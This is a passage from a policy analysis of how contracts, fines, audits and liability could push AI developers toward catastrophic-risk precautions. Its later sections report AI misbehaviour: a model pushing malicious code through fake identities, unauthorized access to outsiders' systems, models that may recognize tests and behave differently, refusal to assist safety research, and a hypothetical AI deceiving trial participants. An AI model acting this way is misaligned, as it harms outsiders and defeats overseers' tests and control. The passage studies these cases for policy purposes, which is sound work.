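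Buyers also had trouble being strict with suppliers they could not replace. NASA had no other source of motors, tanks or experienced shuttle ground crews. The Energy Department was in a stronger position because the government owns the Los Alamos laboratory, and a new operator can take over the buildings and most of the staff, as one did in 2018. After Challenger, NASA similarly planned to build the factory for its advanced motor on government land. An agency that rents access to an AI model owns neither the model nor the computers it runs on, which puts it closer to NASA's position in 1986.

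A handful of cases can show how a clause might fail, but not how often clauses work. These contracts are well known because something went wrong. If a contractor once postponed a doomed launch to avoid a penalty, nobody would have investigated, and the case would not appear here. The Columbia board's investigators warned that it is extremely difficult to link the accident to the structure of NASA's contracts.

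The shuttle flew 87 times without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but this record is ambiguous evidence about whether catastrophe clauses work. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. If the chance of losing a shuttle had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been only about 3%. The risk therefore probably fell after 1986, although a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. NASA added catastrophe clauses to its tank contracts in those years, but it also redesigned the booster joint, changed how it paid Thiokol and flew with many more inspections of the motors. The flight record is not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

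## What AI purchase contracts and rules now say

NASA and the US Energy Department at least named a sum that a contractor would lose after a disaster, but the AI contracts that researchers have examined deal mostly with other matters. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

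| Kind of provision | Examples | Share of provisions | Number per 100 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | Indemnification, events beyond anyone's control | 77% | 1,350 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting duties | 5.3% | 93 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, access controls, notice of breaches | 3.0% | 53 |
| Fairness and accountability | Tests for bias, non-discrimination | 2.4% | 42 |

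Counting clauses this way gives strong and weak ones equal weight. Indemnification, a promise to cover someone else's losses, falls under boilerplate, although it could matter more than any other term after a catastrophe. The 77% figure therefore doesn't prove that vendors have little at stake. The small shares are more informative. With about 113 cybersecurity provisions across 215 contracts, at least 100 contracts had none, though the state may have kept its security rules in a separate document.

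State contracts also tend to be small and long. The Electronic Privacy Information Center assembled a larger collection of 621 contracts, with a median value of about $1 million and an average length of seven years. Under the running example's illustrative figures, a developer would spend at most $2,000 a year on precautions to protect a million-dollar contract. The top ten vendors' contracts were worth just over $715 million together, enough to support about $1.4 million a year in precautions.

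In 2013 Michigan bought a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and over two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari note that neither the MiDAS contract nor the contract for the system that replaced it had meaningful requirements for bias tests or independent audits. Such clauses would probably have helped, because 93% of the accusations were false and an auditor who checked ten of them would almost certainly have noticed the problem. An auditor looking for a catastrophic flaw can't rely on this method, because there isn't a large set of past errors to sample.

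Their proposals include shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". Under that rule, a developer could lose its next contract over missing tests, even if no failure had occurred. The rule might also spread quickly, because more than four-fifths of the contracts in the larger collection came through a purchasing programme in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt.

### Caps in developers' standard terms

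A customer that does not negotiate gets the developer's own terms. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but made no similar promise for claims by people injured by a model. When a developer misses a promised level of uptime, the customer usually gets a credit against a later bill.

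A customer that spends $20 million a year could therefore recover about $20 million after a catastrophe, which would justify the developer spending $40,000 a year on precautions. Most customers would have no such claim, because they would have lost nothing in the catastrophe itself. If every customer could claim the full cap at once, the total would approach a year's revenue, which for Anthropic was running at $47 billion by May 2026, close to the required stake of $50 billion.

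The liability cap does not bind bystanders, because they never agreed to it. They can still sue the developer under ordinary liability law and could recover up to the value of its assets plus any insurance that does not exclude AI. The developer's largest legal exposure is therefore outside its sales contracts.

### The General Services Administration's clause

In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government ownership of what its staff typed into a model and what came out, and barred vendors from training models on either. It also required vendors to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

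The reporting duty took its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which concerns threats to information and computer systems. That definition would probably cover the theft of a model's parameters from a government system, but probably not a model helping a user design a weapon while every computer worked normally. Ninety days is also a short time to keep evidence of harm that may take years to surface.

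The draft gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors did not have to retrain their models to comply. If an agency ended a contract because the model broke GSA's "unbiased AI principles", which required truthfulness and political neutrality, the vendor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft did not impose this charge for safety failures.

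Industry objected to much of this. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a June revision limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, gave vendors a chance to correct a breach before termination, and let them withhold source code, model parameters and trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but it limits how closely a buyer can inspect a developer's precautions.

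The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulations, a type of policy that agencies can use ahead of formal rulemaking. Vendors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. They have seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend a model at any time. A vendor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

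On a $20 million order, that liability is at most $5 million. If inspectors had a 20% chance of catching missing precautions, as assumed earlier, it would justify spending only $1 million a year on precautions. The rights to test and to receive notice are worth more than the charge, because they give the buyer evidence before anything goes wrong. But the tests examine a model's answers, which reveal little about how well the developer guards the model's parameters, and the seven-day notice period starts only when the vendor identifies the change.

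Suspension could cost a vendor more. GSA's agreement with OpenAI has no minimum order, so an agency that stops using the model stops paying. Whether an agency would stop using it depends on whether it has another model ready.

The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses in two versions, a full one for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and submit to audits. It leaves payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A buyer using it would have a good list of precautions to inspect, but would still have to decide what the supplier loses by neglecting them.

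### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has more bargaining power than any state, and in its dispute with Anthropic it used that power to seek broader rights to use the company's AI. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it approached the company about adding Claude to an internal platform called GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and the department asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). In January 2026, a departmental strategy memo made such wording compulsory for AI contracts.

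Anthropic refused, and on 27 February and 3 March the president and the defence secretary designated it a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record supporting them "slim".

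Two courts have reached opposite results in related cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. She found that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough evidence that the model could be unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

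On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Both sides make arguments that matter beyond this case. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that a tool will keep working. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals court's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer that believes a use is dangerous also has reason to see restricting it as a precaution.

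The Pentagon used its power to seek freedom of use and an uninterrupted supply, which are different from care against accidents and in some cases conflict with it. A developer that loses a two-year contract worth up to $200 million loses up to $100 million a year in revenue, the same as the cost of precautions in the running example. If keeping a restriction lowered the risk of catastrophe by the same 0.2 percentage points, the developer would again need $50 billion at stake before the restriction was worth keeping. If the restriction did not lower the risk, the buyer could remove it without losing any safety. The dispute does not show whether Anthropic's restrictions lower the risk.

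The episode also differs from NASA's settlements with its contractors because the buyer imposed a severe sanction on a supplier it still needed. Military commanders had reportedly become so dependent on Claude that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. Yet Anthropic survived the sanction. Its value rose by more than half between May and November, and GSA announced its discount on Claude in October. Even the largest single buyer may control only a modest part of what a leading developer has to lose.

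### What two parties cannot settle by contract

Hours after the Pentagon announced its action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the sensitive uses to existing laws and military policies. After a public backlash, it added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its "safety stack", the software that monitors requests and can block them.

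Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that agreements like these are a poor substitute for public law. They bind only the parties who signed them, and those parties can change them without public debate. When an agreement's limits refer to existing law, the government interprets that law first and acts on its interpretation. A vendor that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money later. Some defence agreements also fall outside the normal system for contract disputes, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated.

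Cancelling the contract is not much better, because it removes the technology altogether and the disputed use has already happened by then. Tillipman considers OpenAI's safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection, because software can stop a use as it occurs. But it is unclear which term takes precedence if the software blocks a use the contract allows.

Tillipman focuses on restraining the government, whereas a catastrophe clause restrains the developer, but much of the argument applies to both because bystanders take part in neither negotiation. Layers of contracts weaken control further. For example, the military also uses Claude through a system built by Palantir, another contractor, so a term in Anthropic's own agreement may not govern that use.

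Kim and Kesari are more hopeful about contracts, partly because a purchasing office can change its clauses without waiting for a legislature. Their case is strongest for audits, test results and notices of changes, which the buyer wants anyway and can get at little cost. It is weaker for a penalty large enough to protect the public, because the vendor would charge the buyer for accepting it, as Lockheed Martin proposed to charge NASA.

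### Why business customers pay for fewer everyday errors

Private buyers push developers to make models safer, but mainly by reducing errors that cost the buyers money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms, not the developer, bear the cost of such accidents.

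The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access, and the firms can pay for further training before they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β

where N is the total amount of safety training data that benefits the firm, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them.

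A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain is a rival's loss, it has a reason to buy more safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. If five firms sell fairly similar services (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from zero to one) and β equals one, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for a level of safety about 53% higher than the level that would maximize the industry's total profit.

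The developer, by contrast, invests too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but it captures only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it has half of the bargaining power, and that doubling its training data is worth about 41% more to the firms (Tsoy's transfer parameter at 0.5). If the firms still do some training of their own, a developer that charges subscriptions invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. One that charges by the token, as GSA's suppliers do, invests only about 18%, because token charges also discourage use. Minimum safety standards can raise investment in the model, although very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market.

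Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the mechanism would probably fail for them. A travel agency gains customers when a rival's chatbot makes an embarrassing mistake, but it gains nothing from being slightly less likely to contribute to a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. If all travel agencies use the same model, the disaster may also hit them all at once. A developer could therefore satisfy demanding business customers by reducing errors every year, while neglecting work on catastrophic risks that none of them would pay for. Public agencies lack even the competitive motive, since a benefits office does not lose claimants to a rival.

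### Fines and delayed releases

Fines set by law do not depend on what any customer negotiates. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's attorney general created a unit in November to enforce the act.

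The table compares these sums with the $50 billion stake. Its last column shows how likely the sanction must be in any year when the developer skips its $100 million of precautions, assuming a careful developer never incurs it.

| Sanction | Most the developer could lose | Share of $50 billion | Necessary chance of the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | Too small even if certain |
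| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | Too small even if certain |
| GSA decommissioning costs, $20 million order | $5 million | 0.01% | Too small even if certain |
| EU, on annual revenue of $47 billion | $1.4 billion | 2.8% | 7% |
| EU, on annual revenue of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 4.2% | 5% |
| Delayed release, at the cost assumed earlier | $2 billion | 4% | 5% |

The two revenue figures are roughly the rates that Anthropic reached in May and OpenAI reached in October. The EU bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, which would be much lower for companies growing this fast. The Commission can also impose less than the maximum.

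None of these sanctions comes close to $50 billion, but they would need to be that large only if the authorities had to wait for a catastrophe before acting. The European Commission can act when a developer breaks the rules, even if no catastrophe follows. The rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission had a one in ten chance of proving that a developer had skipped the precautions in the example, a $1.4 billion fine would be enough to deter the developer. Europe's law is therefore much stronger than a comparison with $50 billion suggests, provided that the Commission has inspectors who can recognize missing precautions.

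A developer would have to commit about 100 separate violations, with punishment certain for each, before California's fines outweighed the same saving. The law penalizes large developers for failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report break-ins and other serious incidents, making false statements about risk, and departing from their own framework. These requirements give the public useful information, but a developer decides much of what its framework promises, so a company that fears fines could make the promises easier to keep.

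Since 2024, US officials have tested some of the most capable models before release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If officials can also delay a release, the developer risks losing sales rather than paying a fine. Unlike most penalties, a delay can be borne by a company of any size and imposed before anyone is hurt. If the delay would cost the developer $2 billion, a 5% chance of officials discovering that it had skipped the precautions would be enough to deter it.

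A delay would reward safety only if careless developers were more likely to face one. If officials held back every new model for a month, a careful company would lose as much as a careless one. The same would be true if officials used access to settle other disputes with a company. Testing before release also reveals more about a model's behaviour than about its developer's security.

Small developers have the least to lose under these rules. A start-up with $100 million in revenue faces a maximum EU fine of 15 million euros, far less than the $100 million it could save by skipping the precautions. California's fines apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with an equally dangerous model would also not have a market value like Anthropic's or OpenAI's at stake.

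## What tests and incident reports reveal about an AI developer's precautions

A European fine or a delayed release deters a developer from skipping precautions only if officials have a fair chance of noticing. They could examine the developer's inputs (staff, computing power and security controls), its models' test results, and any incidents or near misses. Nobody has measured how well any of these predicts a catastrophe, so the last column of the table is based on reasoning about causes.

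| What a contract could pay for | Who can verify it | How a developer could game it | Link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and computing power | An auditor with payroll and usage records | Easily, by relabelling ordinary work | Plausible but loose |
| Security controls | Outside experts who try to break in | With difficulty, if the experts choose when and how | Close for theft of a model, weak for the model's own conduct |
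| Test results | A laboratory with access to the model | Fairly easily, by training for the test | Close for the behaviour tested, uncertain beyond it |
| Incidents and near misses | Mostly the developer, sometimes a victim | Easily, by not looking or not reporting | Close if the incident resembles the early steps of a catastrophe |

### Staff, computing power and security controls

A developer controls its own inputs, so a careful one will not fail an audit of them through bad luck. But it is hard to decide which inputs count as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer required to devote 10% of its computing power to safety could count work it would have done anyway. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the research team within a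 year, and outsiders could not check how much computing power the team had received.

Hours of computing also measure effort poorly when AI systems do some of the research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had four models act as coding assistants at an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research.

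A documented security control can still fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens what a model is used for. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. An auditor who checked each month only that the classifier existed would probably have missed the gap. A buyer should therefore pay for controls that outside experts have recently tried to defeat.

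### An outside review that agreed with the developer

Anthropic had made that disclosure in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. Part of the report concerns misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developer would not want. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. These claims implied a very low risk. Anthropic instead rated the risk "low" because it was unsure of them, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

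METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

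The reviewers' best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

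A buyer who had promised a bonus for a verdict of "low risk" would have paid it and gotten almost no care in return, because a careless developer with an equally limited model would probably have received the same verdict. In the formula for inspections, the stake must be at least B divided by the difference between a careless developer's chance of failing and a careful one's, so no affordable stake is large enough when that difference is close to zero.

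Giving reviewers wider access only partly solves the problem. For a second review, METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so an agency reading the public version has to rely on METR's judgment.

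Anthropic has a fair reason to keep research secrets from its rivals, but that reason doesn't apply to a government customer. A contract could let the developer redact the public version while a few cleared officials read the full evidence. The contract should also set its own thresholds. Developers may have sensible reasons to change theirs, but they should not be able to earn a payment by doing so. Anthropic's August document changed the company's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

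### A near miss at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

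In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Three days after the activity began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

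A contract would have to classify this event, and the parties could reasonably disagree about how. The developer could say that ordinary customers do not get models without filters, that AISI had not told the model to avoid real people, and that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. The buyer could reply that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and that it sometimes did so even when it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic accepted part of the blame. It had separately found incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed those incidents and this one to poor operational security, to the models' biased reasoning in service of the task, and to their willingness to do harm to complete it.

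Under the Energy Department's sliding scale, a contractor can lose up to about a quarter of its fee for a near miss that leads to a federal investigation. That scale suits incidents during a customer's normal use, but not tests like AISI's. AISI can switch off the filters only with the developer's cooperation, and a developer that had to pay for whatever testers provoked would stop cooperating. For test incidents, the contract should instead require the developer to investigate and show that it has fixed the fault, and penalize it if it doesn't.

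The seriousness of a near miss should depend on how far the model got, what stopped it, and how closely the incident resembles a catastrophe. It is mildly reassuring when a planned safeguard works, but a stranger who happened to look closely may not be there next time. Malicious code in a widely used project can spread to everyone who installs it, so this incident is a much better warning sign than a rude answer.

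### Scores from models that recognize the test

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each, a model was given a cybersecurity task with a permitted target but could attack an outsider instead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. It also examines the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in other runs.

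| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
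| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

A buyer who paid for low attack rates would pay Anthropic well for the improvement after Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the newer models may have recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model in March was about the same problem.

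Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, but attacks in 40% of the cases it takes to be real. It will attack in only 2% of tests (40% of the 5% it doesn't recognize), but in 40% of similar situations in actual use.

Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, since models sometimes conclude that they are in a simulation when they are not.

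Two models can both score zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly did not attack because attacking was not allowed, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. These explanations come from the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate.

Tests need to observe what a model does, because its answers to questions may not match its actions. AISI replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run. After AISI also added a section saying not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A contract that paid for good answers to a safety questionnaire would not have penalized the developer for these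 attacks.

An agency buying a model can build tests from records of its own past work, which are harder to distinguish from real work, and check samples of what the model does in daily use. This is better than requiring that models seldom mention being tested, because the simplest way for a developer to meet that target is to train its models not to mention it, which would leave the agency worse informed.

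### Why a safety record ages quickly

METR's October review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time the review appeared, METR had already assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1. For that assessment, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

The clean-record calculations at the start assumed a constant failure rate, but AISI's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The attack rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and it rose from zero to 7% and then 32% over three successive OpenAI models. A customer who had used GPT-5.5 for a year without a failure would have learned little about GPT-6 Astra.

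If a developer replaces its model every four months, each model's record is too short to tell a buyer much. In the running example, four months without a failure would raise a buyer's confidence that the developer was careful from 50% to only 50.02%. A contract should therefore restart the record whenever the model changes and require new tests before the agency switches to the new model. Security teams, monitoring and reporting habits last longer than any model, so regular inspections of the company remain useful across several releases.

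The calculations also assumed independent trials, but the 2026 incidents were far from independent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet although its instructions said it was offline. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of runs in which Claude might have had internet access. These runs were not independent trials of the company's precautions, because a single mistake could affect many of them.

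In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them. AISI describes the 19 actions in the incident as a few connected behaviours. If a contract charged $1 million per incident, the bill could be $19 million for the actions, $10 million for the affected runs or perhaps $1 million for the underlying fault. The contract should count faults and base each charge on the fault's severity.

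Statisticians have a standard formula for how much correlated results are worth:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If 300 agencies run the same model and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, their combined record provides about as much evidence as ten independent records, and at a correlation of 0.5 it provides about as much as two.

### Getting developers to report incidents

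The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found its first three incidents only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. That search missed a set of records, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Under a contract with a fixed penalty for every reported incident, Anthropic would have paid more because it searched, while a developer that had never searched could have reported no incidents and paid nothing.

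A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

Suppose a reported incident costs the developer 5 million dollars and a hidden one has a 10% chance of coming to light. The penalty for concealment must then exceed 50 million. If prompt reporting reduces the penalty for the incident to 1 million, the penalty for concealment need only exceed 10 million, which is much easier to put in a contract. GSA's 72-hour deadline could define "prompt". The developer should also have a duty to search its records for incidents, and inspectors should check that it does. Otherwise, it could avoid penalties by not looking.

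Aviation regulators have long offered leniency in exchange for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration started a national reporting scheme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

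NASA removes names from the aviation safety reports it receives. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Aviation staff have submitted well over a million reports, which is good evidence that leniency and a neutral recipient encourage reporting. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, since flying became safer for many other reasons too. The number of reports also can't show how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary.

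The scheme would need changes for AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so removing names from a report would do little to hide its source. A company also does not share the danger, as a pilot does with passengers, so an AI contract needs a stronger threat against concealment, like the daily fines for fuel-tank owners who failed to report a suspected leak.

Employees can make such a threat credible, because they often know what inspectors do not. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain staff who report catastrophic risks. The federal False Claims Act goes further by letting a private person sue a contractor that has cheated the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Brian Markus, a former senior cybersecurity manager at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its security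 controls under NASA and defence contracts. Aerojet paid $9 million to settle the case in 2022, of which Markus received $2.61 million.

A contractor that loses such a case can owe three times the government's loss. If a developer lied about its precautions and a court treated an entire $200 million contract as lost, the developer would owe $600 million. A one in six chance of exposure would then cancel out the $100 million it saves in a year by skipping the precautions. A court might well put the loss much lower, since the agency did receive a working model, and Aerojet's settlement was far smaller. The law also covers only false claims, so an employee can use it to expose skipped precautions only if the contract made the developer certify those specific precautions in writing.

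## Proposals to charge or reward AI developers before harm occurs

A developer that lies about its precautions can owe the government money, but one that openly runs a large risk owes nothing until something goes wrong. Some scholars want to charge developers for the risk itself. In the running example, whose figures are illustrative, a system causes an average of $600 million of harm a year without precautions (0.3% of $200 billion) and $200 million with them. If the developer had to pay for the average harm every year, spending $100 million on precautions would cut its bill by $400 million. Even a company with $1 billion could pay that bill, so a developer would have a reason to take precautions without having $50 billion to lose.

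A charge of this kind gives the developer enough reason to take precautions if

charge without precautions − charge with precautions ≥ B

where B is again the cost of the precautions. The example leaves some room for error, since charging a quarter of the expected harm would be enough. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and the estimate has to fall when the developer takes more care.

### Punitive damages for near misses

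The worst catastrophes would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working, so victims could never collect damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers earlier through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, the developer would pay for that risk as well as for the harm done.

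Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors about the shortfall. Some participants fall ill and sue. The developer is lucky that the system misbehaved in such a limited way, because it could not have been sure of this beforehand.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages in each case:

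N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensation expected for all the smaller harms the system causes. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the smaller harms.

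Suppose the developer in the running example skipped its precautions, so N is $600 million. Its system harms trial patients and makes billing errors that cost businesses money.

| Case | Compensation | Elasticity | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived trial patients | $1 million | 1 | $375 million |
| Billing errors | $3 million | 0.2 | $225 million |

The average elasticity, weighted by compensation, is 0.4. The patients suffered a quarter of the harm, but their case accounts for more than half of the punitive damages because it is more informative about the catastrophic risk. The two awards total $600 million, but would have totaled $200 million if the developer had taken its precautions.

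A developer might try to eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and relies on the elasticities to limit it. If the developer stopped its system from deceiving patients but changed nothing else, the formula would move all $600 million to the billing case. But a jury seems very unlikely to award that much for $3 million of billing errors, and a developer that eliminated every small harm would pay nothing.

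### Can a jury estimate a one-in-a-million risk?

Weil would have the jury estimate N as a reasonable developer would have before releasing the system. Experts could test whether the system could cause each kind of catastrophe, and then how likely it was to do so. The sum of the results would be a minimum for N, because the experts might have missed some possibilities.

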